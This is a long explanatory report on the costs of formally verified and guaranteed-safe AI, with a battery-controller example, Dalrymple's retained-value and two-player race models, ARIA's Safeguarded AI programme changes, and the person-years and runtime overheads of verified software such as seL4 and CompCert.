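# The performance and cost penalties of formally verified and guaranteed-safe AI systems

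## The parts of a guaranteed-safe system and where each one costs something

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that other people can audit. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded similar work in its Safeguarded AI programme. The guarantee covers every case that a mathematical description of the world allows, whereas the more usual approach of training a system, testing it and releasing it if the tests go well enough covers only the cases tested.

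Guaranteed-safe designs have three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, often a bound on the probability of harm. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks whether the system, or a single action, meets the specification relative to the world model. If the check succeeds, the verifier produces a *proof certificate*, which is evidence that a small trusted program can check regardless of how it was found.

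A proof certificate holds only relative to the world model. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof certificate settles only verification. If the model misdescribes the world, or the specification omits something people care about, harm can happen even though the proof is correct. A standard objection to the approach is that nobody can model the open world well enough.

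### One decision of a battery controller

A grid battery earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. Suppose the owner leaves the timing to a neural network trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The network has learned a *policy*, a rule that maps each situation (charge level, price, forecast) to an action, here an amount of power to charge or discharge. The policy's *return* is the total reward it collects, here roughly revenue minus wear on the cells.

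The owner also wants the charge to stay within limits, say between 10% and 90% of capacity. The owner could reduce the controller's reward whenever the charge goes outside them, and *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (2024) lists a controller that learned these same limits this way. This discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, so the owner needs the three parts for a guarantee.

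A simple world model for a battery appears in the work of Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2024), in *CommonPower*, a software tool for simulating and controlling power systems. Leaving out self-discharge, the charging half of it is:

next charge = present charge + η × energy drawn from the grid

Here η is the charging efficiency, which varies with temperature and charge level. In Eichelbeck and colleagues' example, experiments show only that it lies between 0.90 and 0.99.

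Suppose a 100 MWh battery holds 80 MWh (the figures in this example are invented, except for the efficiency range). Power is cheap, and the network proposes drawing 11 MWh over the next hour. The world model predicts a final charge between 89.90 MWh, if η is 0.90, and 90.89 MWh, if η is 0.99. The verifier rejects the proposal because part of that range is above the specification's ceiling of 90 MWh.

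The battery still needs an action for that hour, so CommonPower's safeguard can search for the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which here means drawing about 10.1 MWh. *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation via Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) applies the same correction to a whole schedule. It minimises the squared distance between the network's schedule and the corrected one, subject to the charge limits at every step, so the corrected schedule meets those limits however bad the network's output is.

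A safeguard also has to account for what happens after the coming hour, because an action can be harmless now and leave no safe action later. Eichelbeck and colleagues therefore require that some input can always steer the system into a set of states where it can remain safe indefinitely. A battery can usually meet this requirement by staying idle, but it is harder for a heated building, because the heat pump affects the indoor temperature only after a delay.

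### Before deployment, at run time, or at handover

Safeguards like the one above, which check every action at run time, are called shields or safety filters. They are convenient because nobody has to prove anything about the network. *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026) proves that a battery's charge stays within its limits whatever the network's weights are. In exchange, the system has to run a check at every decision.

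Engineers can instead check the network once, before deployment. This adds no delay while the controller is running, but the proof has to cover every charge level, price and forecast that the network might receive. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one verification tool, describes two ways of doing this. A general-purpose solver can solve the network's constraints exactly, or the verifier can calculate bounds guaranteed to contain every possible output for a given region of inputs. Calculating bounds scales better but is less precise. Either way, the proof holds only for the weights that were checked, so engineers have to check the network again if they retrain it.

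Another option is to check only the AI's finished product, such as tomorrow's charging schedule or a short control program, and not the AI itself or its individual moves. The AI can then be arbitrarily large and opaque, because only the product controls the battery. This seems like the natural arrangement for language models that write code, but programs are much harder to judge than single numbers.

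### Why a sound verifier refuses safe actions

A verifier is *sound* if it never approves anything that violates the specification. A sound verifier can still make a *false rejection*, which means refusing something safe that it cannot prove safe. In the battery example, if the true efficiency that day was 0.90, drawing 11 MWh would have been fine. If it was anything above 0.91, the refusal was right. The verifier cannot distinguish these two cases, so it has to refuse in both. Better measurements would narrow the range and reduce false rejections, but they take work to make.

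False rejections also come from approximations in the calculation. With one uncertain number, the verifier only needs to try its two extremes. In more complicated systems, the exact set of reachable states often takes too much computation to find, so verifiers compute a larger set that contains it. If any of the extra states breaks the specification, the verifier issues a rejection, even though the real system can never reach that state. CommonPower limits the computation by accepting only models for which two corner cases bound everything in between.

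Verifying programs faces a deeper obstacle that better data and faster computers do not remove. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a program that searches for a solution to a mathematical puzzle and opens a safe only if it finds one. Opening the safe is forbidden, so the program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. One version searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, but nobody has proved this, so no verifier can currently certify the program.

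Every sound verifier fails to approve some safe program, and the proof does not depend on open problems. Given any sound verifier, one can write a program that searches for the verifier's approval of that same program and opens the safe if it finds it. A sound verifier can never approve this program, because the program would then find the approval and open the safe. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays shut, so the program is safe but unapproved. It is only slightly longer than the verifier's own code.

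Limiting programs to T steps lets the verifier settle every case by running the program for T steps in isolation. But Pérez-Acle proves that any pre-check that is always right needs about as long in the worst case. A check that is faster on every program must therefore sometimes abstain or make mistakes.

These worst-case theorems show that some false rejections are unavoidable, but not how often they occur or whether they matter much in practice. In Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction arose in adversarial cases, not typical ones. Random programs are a poor stand-in for what an AI would write. But a developer can ask the AI for a simpler program that does the same job and is easier to prove safe, and the verifier never has to judge every possible program.

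A more encouraging theorem applies to controllers that act step by step. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that if a policy learns with the least restrictive filter that still keeps the system safe, the filter does not reduce its long-run performance compared with the best safe policy. An unchecked AI that benefits from dangerous behaviour could still perform better. Any long-run shortfall against the best safe policy must come from imperfect learning or from a filter that is stricter than necessary, as filters that rely on uncertain models usually are.

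### The ladder of world models

How often the verifier withholds approval, and how far its approval can be trusted, depend on the world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues rank the options. A black-box simulator, a network that has learned to predict what happens next but whose workings nobody can interpret, ranks near the bottom. Causal models produced by machine learning and tested by people against existing scientific models rank higher, followed by causal models that human experts have fully audited. Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the fundamental laws of physics rank higher still.

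A black-box simulator ranks low even when it predicts well. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, dynamics or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions. A verifier that relies on such a simulator can prove things only about the simulator, and we have to trust that they also hold for the battery.

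The battery equation would sit near the audited rung. An engineer can read every term in it and knows which experiments produced the efficiency range, though the range might not hold for an ageing battery in a heatwave. A model on the physics rung would need a proof that also covers ageing and heat. Higher rungs offer more safety because the proof must cover such conditions, but producing it takes far more work than fitting a network to logged data.

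Researchers are trying to make the middle levels of the ladder less demanding. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that are both predictive and open to formal analysis, and points to existing methods that learn a simplified model along with a measure of its error. The paper presents a research vision. It shows that some of the pieces exist, but not that anyone has combined them.

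### Four kinds of penalty

A guaranteed-safe system has four kinds of penalties, and the most obvious is lost return. The battery that draws 10.1 MWh instead of 11 has less cheap energy to sell in the evening, and it loses a little more each time the verifier is stricter than necessary.

Checking each decision also adds delay. In the 2026 study of battery dispatch whose guarantee holds for any weights, the network and its filter together took 0.11 seconds per step, compared with 2.7 seconds for an exact optimiser. Both are fast enough for a battery that is adjusted once an hour. Keeping a grid's frequency stable requires much faster decisions. For that task, Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, designed a filter that reduces to a fixed formula, so the controller doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem in real time.

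Extra computation is counted separately from delay because it can cost money without delaying anything. For example, a proof about a whole network can take days on rented machines, which the owner has to pay for even if the proof is finished before the battery is connected.

The last penalty is engineering labour and the delay it causes. Eichelbeck and colleagues write that engineers generally design safeguards by hand for each case, which is tedious for practitioners and can be prohibitively hard for non-experts. Their tool derives the safeguard automatically, but someone still has to supply the equations, the limits and the efficiency range. Until that work is done, the battery runs on the old system. If a controller has a useful life of five years and its model takes an extra six months to build, the owner loses a tenth of the benefit, in addition to any loss from actions the verifier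 blocks.

### Retained value, and compared with what

Two formulas put these costs on one scale:

retained value = value from the guaranteed-safe system ÷ value from the baseline

penalty = 1 − retained value

The usual baseline is the same AI without the checks. Suppose the battery would earn £1.00 million a year with the unchecked network and £0.94 million with the checked one. Retained value is then 0.94 and the penalty is 6%. If human traders currently earn £0.80 million with the battery, retained value against that baseline is 1.175 and the penalty is minus 17.5%. The first comparison measures what the checks cost, but the second is the one that matters to an owner who would never run the unchecked network.

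Real operations leave room for a negative penalty. The control room of the National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances supply and demand in Great Britain. Its *Skip rates* defines a skip as an instruction that costs more than an available alternative. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the skip rate for batteries averaged 49% in the first half of 2025 and 38% in the first half of 2026. The trend is in some dispute, since the analytics firm Modo Energy published *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* in September 2026. NESO has put the cost of energy skips at £2.9 million a month. Not all of that could be saved, because some skips reflect real limits of the network and the assets.

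Conventional automation can also serve as the baseline. Tabas and Zhang found in simulation that their learned controller with its filter was more cost-effective than robust linear control, a standard method, while giving the same safety guarantee, so the penalty relative to that method was negative.

Published figures often use yet another measure. The 2026 battery study with the 0.11-second controller reports a cost 6.9% above that of the exact optimiser. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the safety filter, because the study doesn't compare the controller with the same network unfiltered. It also measures the gap in cost, and the gap in savings can be much larger. If running without a battery cost 100, the optimiser 80 and the safe controller 6.9% more than the optimiser, about 85.5, the safe controller would save 14.5 instead of 20, which is over a quarter less.

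Finally, the baseline may have no meaningful value. Eichelbeck and colleagues simulated 48 hours in a house with a battery and a heat pump, where the indoor temperature had to stay between 20°C and 22°C. A controller that trusted its weather forecast broke the limit after roughly 30 hours, which ended the run. The robust versions all finished, with total costs between 58.22 and 58.86. Calculating a penalty from these results requires assigning a cost to the failure, and assigning zero makes the unchecked controller look better than it is.

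## How large a loss proponents expect and rivals could accept

Retained value can also be measured for AI as a whole, by comparing a society that uses powerful AI only inside guaranteed-safe systems with one that uses it freely. Few people have put a number on this, and the most detailed attempt is by David Dalrymple, the first director of the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), counts it as a success if guaranteed-safe AI retains 16.9% of the value for ten years. Some proponents expect to lose far less than the other 83.1%, and some sceptics expect to lose nearly everything.

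### Estimates from no loss to total loss

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect no loss of performance. In their plan, neural networks discover how to do a task, AI tools rewrite the method as ordinary software with a proof attached, and people deploy only the software. They argue that a network's advantage lies in learning, and that a trained network is just one of many ways to run a massively parallel computation, so ordinary software can be as efficient. It might do better, since older methods beat networks on some basic tasks, such as interpolation in a few dimensions.

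These proponents expect almost no penalty for running the systems, but a large and possibly enormous cost for building them. They ask how much human survival is worth and suggest figures of $1 trillion and $50 trillion, compared with a world economy of $105 trillion.

Achieving zero loss depends on the rewriting step. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need at least human-level general intelligence to turn its own black-box knowledge into code, in which case the method could arrive too late. A compact program may also not exist. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. If most good policies are similarly complex, the rewritten software would either be too complicated to verify or lose some of the network's skill. They suspect that an interpretable world model is often easier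 to build than an interpretable policy, though they call this an empirical question.

They themselves claim, more cautiously, that guaranteed-safe AI could plausibly be feasible "while remaining competitive with AI systems without such guarantees", and they give no figure for the penalty. Their main economic argument is that many systems can share the costs. Developers have to repeat thorough testing for every new AI system, which tempts them to cut corners, but they can reuse a specification and a verification method.

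This argument is convincing for fixed costs. If engineers spend six months modelling one type of battery, they can spread the expense over a hundred identical batteries. The argument doesn't apply to recurring costs, such as the return lost to false rejections.

At the other extreme, *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He very much doubts that anyone could design a general AI and prove in advance that it would never stray far from its goal, except for a fictitious design needing an infeasible amount of computation. If he is right, retained value would be roughly zero. His claim is a judgement rather than a calculated result, and it concerns general intelligence, so it has little bearing on a battery controller whose world model fits on one line.

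Dalrymple reports that many people think quantitative guarantees are either impossible or would take too long and deliver too little compared with using frontier models directly. He places this "current perception" on a chart in the thesis at 30 years of research to get 3% of the value of unconstrained AI.

### Why the narrow goal and the strategic goal differ

Dalrymple's thesis has two goals that look inconsistent. The narrow one is ambitious, because the programme's machine-learning track was supposed to produce a controller with verified safety bounds that beat uncertified controllers on both performance and resilience, at least in simulation. A demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, would then improve on existing operations, so there would be a gain in that domain instead of a penalty.

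The much more modest strategic goal is for guaranteed-safe AI to deliver more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value while the restriction lasts, and to make the world resilient enough within 15 years to lift the restriction.

Both goals can be met because they are measured against different totals. The narrow goal concerns a single task, while the strategic goal concerns everything unconstrained AI could do, including work for which nobody knows how to write a world model or a specification. If guaranteed-safe AI did 10% better than unconstrained AI in uses that make up a fifth of AI's potential value, but was unusable everywhere else, the overall penalty would still be 78%.

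Dalrymple also wanted the narrow tests to be in areas that scientists already understand in principle, where events are reasonably predictable, an existing method provides a baseline, and AI is currently too unreliable to use. These criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but they select the tasks where guarantees carry the smallest penalties and are most valuable, so a win there would have been weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

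### How 16.9% becomes 66%

The strategic goal rests on a small model in Appendix B of the thesis. Dalrymple assumes that society restricts itself to guaranteed-safe AI for T years and during that time gets a fraction α₀ of the value it would otherwise have had. After T years the restriction ends and nothing more is lost. Value in later years counts for less, by a factor of γ per year. Retained value over the whole future, α, is then:

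α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

The first term is the value from the restricted years and the second is the value from all the years after them. Dalrymple sets γ to 1/1.0533, because the US federal funds rate was 5.33% when he wrote. With T at ten years, γ^T is 0.595, which means that the first ten years contain 40.5% of all discounted value. With α₀ at 16.9%:

α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

So a loss of 83% for ten years becomes a loss of 34% overall. Nearly nine-tenths of the 0.66 comes from the years after the restriction ends, and α would still be 0.595 if guaranteed-safe AI produced nothing during the restriction. The 0.66 therefore depends mostly on how soon the restriction can end. If it never ended, α would equal α₀ and the loss would stay at 83%.

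The formula also uses a constant yearly value for unconstrained AI. If that value grows, the early years make up a smaller part of the total, so waiting loses less of it. Dalrymple doesn't derive the 16.9% from measurements, so the formula gives the consequences of that figure but isn't evidence for it.

### The two-player game

Rivals might refuse even a 34% loss if they expected to gain by breaking ranks. To examine this, Dalrymple has two players each choose between holding back, which means using only guaranteed-safe AI, and going mainstream. Winning the race with unconstrained AI and no accident is worth 1. An accident is worth 0 to both players. The other assumptions are:

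- Mainstream AI causes an accident with probability 50%, and guaranteed-safe AI with probability 0.6%.
- Each player wins half the time if both make the same choice. A player who holds back alone wins 5% of the time.
- Losing to a mainstream rival who avoids an accident is worth 0.1. Losing to a guaranteed-safe rival is worth at least 99% of what the winner gets, because Dalrymple assumes that such a winner would share the benefits.

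These assumptions give the following expected payoffs to a player:

| Player's choice | Rival holds back | Rival goes mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Go mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51 is the payoff for a player who doesn't hold back when the rival does. That player wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which gives 0.475. In the other 5% of cases, the player loses to a rival who shares, which adds about 0.03. The 0.08 is low because a player who holds back alone usually loses and then faces the rival's accident risk.

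Each player does better by matching the rival's choice, whether that is holding back (0.66 against 0.51) or going mainstream (0.28 against 0.08). The game therefore has two *Nash equilibria*, pairs of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each. An agreement can hold without an enforcer as long as the players trust each other, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player would defect even when certain that the other would cooperate.

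They need a fair amount of trust, though. Holding back gains 0.15 if the rival also does so and loses about 0.19 if the rival doesn't. A player should therefore hold back only if the chance that the rival will do the same is at least 57%. (This figure follows from Dalrymple's payoffs, but he doesn't give it.)

This is why the thesis puts so much weight on a global scientific consensus. At the "current perception" of 30 years and 3%, both players would rather race than hold back together. Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would shift the perception to 13 years and 6%, just inside the range where the game is a stag hunt. The 16.9% is his figure for the reality at that point.

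### How much depends on a 50% accident risk

The 50% is the midpoint between certain disaster and certain success, and Dalrymple calls it "minimally confident" rather than offering it as a forecast. His conclusion depends heavily on it. A player who breaks ranks almost always wins the race, so breaking ranks is worth roughly the probability that mainstream AI causes no accident. Holding back together is worth roughly α, so mutual restraint is stable only if α is at least about as large as that probability.

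At 50% risk, this test is easy to meet. The threshold is 0.51, and a ten-year restriction gives an α of 0.595 even when α₀ is zero, so neither player would want to abandon the restriction even if guaranteed-safe AI had no economic value for those ten years. Requiring α₀ to exceed 5% makes little difference. Restraint is stable for restrictions of up to 13 years when α₀ is zero, and up to 14 years when it is 5%.

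The test is much harder to pass at lower risks. The table below gives the smallest α₀ at which mutual restraint is still an equilibrium when the restriction lasts ten years. These values are new calculations from Dalrymple's equations, not results he published. They keep his other assumptions, except that the last column uses a 1% discount rate, which he tries in a separate chart as a rate for the distant future.

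| Accident risk of mainstream AI | α₀ needed, discounting at 5.33% | α₀ needed, discounting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 28% | 0% |
| 20% | 53% | 0% |
| 10% | 78% | 5% |
| 5% | 90% | 58% |

At 10% accident risk, guaranteed-safe AI would need to retain about 78% of the value for neither player to gain by breaking an agreement to hold back. That is more than four times the 16.9% that Dalrymple counts as success. At 16.9%, each player would get 0.66 if both held back and 0.50 if both raced, but a player who raced alone would get 0.89. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both players would gain from the agreement and both would break it. Retaining 16.9% would be enough only if the accident risk were at least 34%.

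So anyone who argues for accepting large penalties also has to argue that mainstream AI is very dangerous or that the players care a lot about the distant future. The 1% column might fit a government that plans generations ahead, but it poorly describes a company that has to raise capital at market rates.

The players' behaviour depends on how large they believe the risk is, and informed people disagree widely about that. Dalrymple has become less worried. The title of a July podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), puts his "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, at 5%. This figure takes into account whatever precautions he expects people to take, so it isn't quite the quantity in the model. But players who used 5% as the accident risk would need guaranteed-safe AI to retain 90% of the value.

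### Turning a computing overhead into a delay

Some of the penalty is extra computation, which one can restate as time. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Suppose that safety checks triple the computation for a task, and that the cost of the checked system falls at the same rate. The time until the checked system costs what the unchecked one costs today is:

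delay in years = ln(overhead) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)

A threefold overhead would mean a delay of ln 3 ÷ ln 5 = 0.68 years if prices fall fivefold a year, or ln 3 ÷ ln 10 = 0.48 years if they fall tenfold, which is roughly six to eight months. A tenfold overhead would mean a delay of 12 to 17 months. These delays are short compared with the ten years in Dalrymple's model, and many buyers would tolerate them.

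The checked system still costs more to run, however, because the unchecked system gets cheaper too. If a task costs £1 without checks and £3 with them today, and the overhead stays threefold, then in six to eight months it will cost about 33p without checks and £1 with them. That difference will still matter to a firm that competes on price with thin margins, however long it waits, but a hospital willing to pay £5 for the task can ignore it.

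The conversion covers only costs that fall with the price of AI. The cost of paying an engineer to audit a world model doesn't fall fivefold each year. Waiting also doesn't recover the return lost to false rejections, since the same conservative check rejects the same safe actions on a faster computer.

A delay of a few months can also be a large loss in itself if being first is worth a lot. In Dalrymple's game, a player who holds back while the other does not wins only one race in twenty, and the loser keeps a tenth of the value. Two companies racing to build the most capable AI might face similar stakes, but a grid operator replacing its dispatch software does not.

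### The programme changes course

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track of its programme, which was supposed to test whether certified AI could compete. It had planned to award £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the track, and its call for proposals scheduled the main phase from early 2026 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple had wanted to use the track to answer people who said that training a provably safe system "wouldn't be economically competitive".

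Dalrymple explains the decision in a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the track was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected none of the applicants.

The cancellation is not evidence that guaranteed-safe AI performs badly. Dalrymple had become more hopeful that general-purpose models could do the modelling and the proofs, which would reduce the cost of guarantees. But faster progress also raises the value of unconstrained AI, and retained value is measured as a fraction of that value, so the penalty could rise or fall. With the track cancelled, ARIA lost its main planned way of finding out which.

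In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new direction in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis. She moves the £18 million to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check models, specifications and proofs. She also judges that there is less chance than before of timely international consensus on a "gatekeeper" workflow, in which powerful AI acts only through a verified safeguard. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping people build secure software, hardware and infrastructure.

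That second judgement removes much of the support for the 5% goal. Dalrymple's players accept a large loss only because each expects the other to accept it too. If consensus is unlikely, the relevant column of his payoff table is the one where the rival goes mainstream, and there a player gets 0.08 by holding back and 0.28 by going mainstream too. According to the description of the July podcast, Dalrymple no longer considers global coordination around safe AI use plausible.

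ARIA also cut back its applications work. ARIA (2024) had planned £5.4 million for a first phase and £8.4 million for a second, but it later dropped the second phase for physical systems such as grids and supply chains. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, this was because events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. Open availability is also a problem for the two-player model, because an agreement between two leading developers is much less useful if other people can download a comparable system and run it without restrictions.

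In place of the second phase, ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's call for the projects, describes eight-week sprints that let teams keep adjusting their ambitions. The projects may well show how much it costs to verify important software, but they are less likely to show how much return a controller loses when it has to satisfy a verifier. Ammann still wants users to evaluate the results against existing baselines, but her thesis doesn't repeat the goal of a certified controller that outperforms uncertified ones.

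The teams from the first applications phase are completing their projects, and public descriptions of their work mostly cover plans and groundwork. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) mentions nine teams and describes two. One is building a workflow that checks AI-based business process systems against probabilistic models. The other, SAGEflex, is writing safety specifications, test problems and software for AI agents that coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. According to the university, system operators have not adopted this kind of AI because it lacks safety guarantees. The relevant baseline for them is therefore their present method.

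A third team, SAILS, works on pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that the team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes, identified promising applications, and begun working with industrial partners to build and test them. Neither ARIA's account of SAILS nor Oxford's announcement compares the performance of a certified system with that of an uncertified one.

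## What it has cost to prove software correct by hand

ARIA's cybersecurity projects will test whether AI can make proofs about production software cheap. Judging the results requires knowing how much work such proofs took before AI systems could write them. A few research teams kept good records of the person-years they spent on their proofs, and they timed the finished software against unverified alternatives.

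### How a proof about a program works

Suppose a short program fills the battery from a list of offers of cheap electricity. Each offer is a non-negative whole number of megawatt-hours.

```
charge = 0
for each offer:
    if charge + offer <= 90:
        charge = charge + offer
```

The specification is that the charge is at most 90 when the program finishes. Testers could try a thousand lists of offers, but there are infinitely many. A proof covers them all by means of an *invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches a particular point. A suitable one here is that the charge is between 0 and 90 whenever the program turns to the next offer. That leaves three *proof obligations*, smaller claims that together imply the specification:

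- The invariant is true at the start, because the charge is 0.
- If the invariant is true before an offer, it is true afterwards. Either the program skips the offer and the charge stays the same, or the charge rises to a number that the test has just compared with 90.
- If the invariant is true at the end, the charge is at most 90.

The second claim is false on a very small processor whose numbers have eight bits and run from −128 to 127. If the charge is 80 and the offer is 60, their sum of 140 wraps round to −116 and passes the test, so the battery is overfilled. Testers might never try that pair, but nobody can finish the proof without dealing with it. Changing the test to `offer <= 90 - charge` fixes this because the invariant keeps the right-hand side between 0 and 90.

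A *solver*, a program that settles logical formulas automatically, can prove obligations as simple as these. For harder ones, people use a *proof assistant* such as Isabelle or Coq, where a person supplies the steps and the software checks them. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that Coq builds a complete proof object, which a small kernel then re-checks. A mistake by the person, or in the code that helps find the steps, therefore can't produce a false theorem.

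Leroy also used this division of labour inside his compiler. One stage, the register allocator, decides which variables share a processor register, and the best methods are hard to prove correct. He left that stage unverified and proved correct a simple checker for its output. If the check fails, compilation stops. Guaranteed-safe AI uses the same arrangement, with an AI in place of the register allocator.

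### Lines of proof and person-years

The best-documented case is seL4, a *microkernel*, meaning the smallest part of an operating system that needs unrestricted access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code always follows an abstract specification. That specification leaves some choices open, such as which of the programs that are ready to run the scheduler picks. A second, more detailed specification fixes these choices. The team proved that the C code follows the detailed specification and that the detailed specification follows the abstract one.

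Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Roughly 9 of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The proof ran to 200,000 lines. Finding and proving more than 150 invariants took 80% of the effort in the first and larger of its two stages.

Leroy's compiler, CompCert, translates a large subset of C into machine code, with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source program prescribes. It took about 3 person-years at first. By 2011 it had grown to 50,000 lines, and the total effort to 4 person-years, according to *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011).

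IronFleet, a Microsoft Research project from 2015, produced two verified programs that run across several computers. One keeps copies of a service in step so that it survives a machine failure, and the other spreads a database over many machines. The developers used Dafny, a language that passes most proof obligations to a solver. The project took 3.7 person-years, including the time spent developing the method.

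| System | Program | Proof | Labour | What remained assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 22 person-years | C compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management, hardware |
| CompCert | about 5,900 lines of Coq | about 32,000 lines | 3 person-years | parser, assembler, linker, Coq itself, the formal definitions of C and of the processor |
| IronFleet | 5,100 lines | 39,300 lines | 3.7 person-years | verifier, C# compiler, a paper argument about how the machines' steps interleave |

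More work can shorten the list of assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that seL4's binary code matches the C source, so the proof no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct.

The HACMS programme, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, used a cheaper method. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how teams rebuilt the software of a quadcopter and an optionally piloted Boeing helicopter, among other vehicles. Within 16 months the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, far more than seL4. Most of that code had no proof of full correctness. The team wrote much of it in a restricted language that rules out memory errors, and proved a few properties of the whole system, such as that the quadcopter drops any message without valid credentials.

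### From 7,500 lines to a million

According to Trustworthy Systems, the 2009 proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. The 11 person-years spent on the kernel-specific proof therefore come to:

11 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 1.5 person-years per thousand lines

Klein and colleagues put their whole kernel project, including design, new research and tools, at about 25 person-years, or 3.3 per thousand lines of code. They expected that a team with their tools could write and verify a similar kernel in 8 person-years, or 1.1 per thousand lines. At these rates, a million lines would take between 1,100 and 3,300 person-years. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

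The true figure could be much higher, because every function has to preserve every invariant. If functions and invariants both grow in proportion to the code, a program 100 times larger has 10,000 times as many pairs to check. Most of those pairs are trivial, since a function that never touches the scheduler's lists can't damage them, so the effort would grow more slowly than that. But Ammann also writes in her thesis for ARIA that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

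The seL4 team also made the kernel easier to verify in ways that many large programs couldn't copy. It runs on a single processor, keeps interrupts mostly switched off, and avoids several common features of C.

A program made of independent parts, though, can take less effort to prove. CompCert is a series of separate passes, each with its own proof of a few thousand lines at most. Fisher and colleagues give this as one reason why it took so much less effort than seL4, whose parts all depend on one another. The other reason is that "the machine code does what the source does" is a short specification, while a correct kernel takes much longer to specify. A million-line system also rarely needs all its code proved. The multiplication is good enough to show that nobody will prove a whole desktop operating system by hand, but I wouldn't use it to set a budget.

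Whether these costs are high depends on the baseline. Under a standard cost model, a conventional kernel of this size would take 4 person-years, half the 8 that Klein and colleagues projected. Their figure calls for some caution because it is a forecast about their own method. They also cite an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for a demanding security certification, which would come to $87 million for seL4. Even at 25 person-years, verification would be cheaper than that unless each person-year cost more than $3.5 million, so this comparison leaves plenty of room for error.

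### How fast verified software runs

A proof takes labour once, plus repairs, but if verification makes the code slower, every run takes longer. Researchers at UCLA reported that the simplifications they needed for verification made their 1970s kernel ten times slower. The measurements below, mostly from Fisher and colleagues' survey of verified systems, are far better.

| Verified software | Unverified rival | Measured result |
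|---|---|---|
| seL4, sending one message | OKL4 2.1 microkernel | 227 processor cycles against 206 |
| Code compiled with CompCert | GCC compiler, second optimisation level | 12% slower |
| Code compiled with CompCert | GCC compiler, no optimisation | about twice as fast |
| SHA-256/HMAC cryptography | OpenSSL 0.9.1c | equal |
| FSCQ file system | xv6 file system | 80% of the performance |
| Quark web browser | WebKit | 24% overhead on ten websites |
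| RockSalt sandbox checker | Google's checker | faster |
| IronFleet replication library | an implementation in the Go language | rival up to 2.4 times the peak throughput |

Some of the unverified programs used for comparison are easy to match. OpenSSL 0.9.1c dates from the late 1990s, and xv6 is a teaching system. Leroy's test suite was small, and he assembled it himself because CompCert didn't support all the features that standard benchmarks use.

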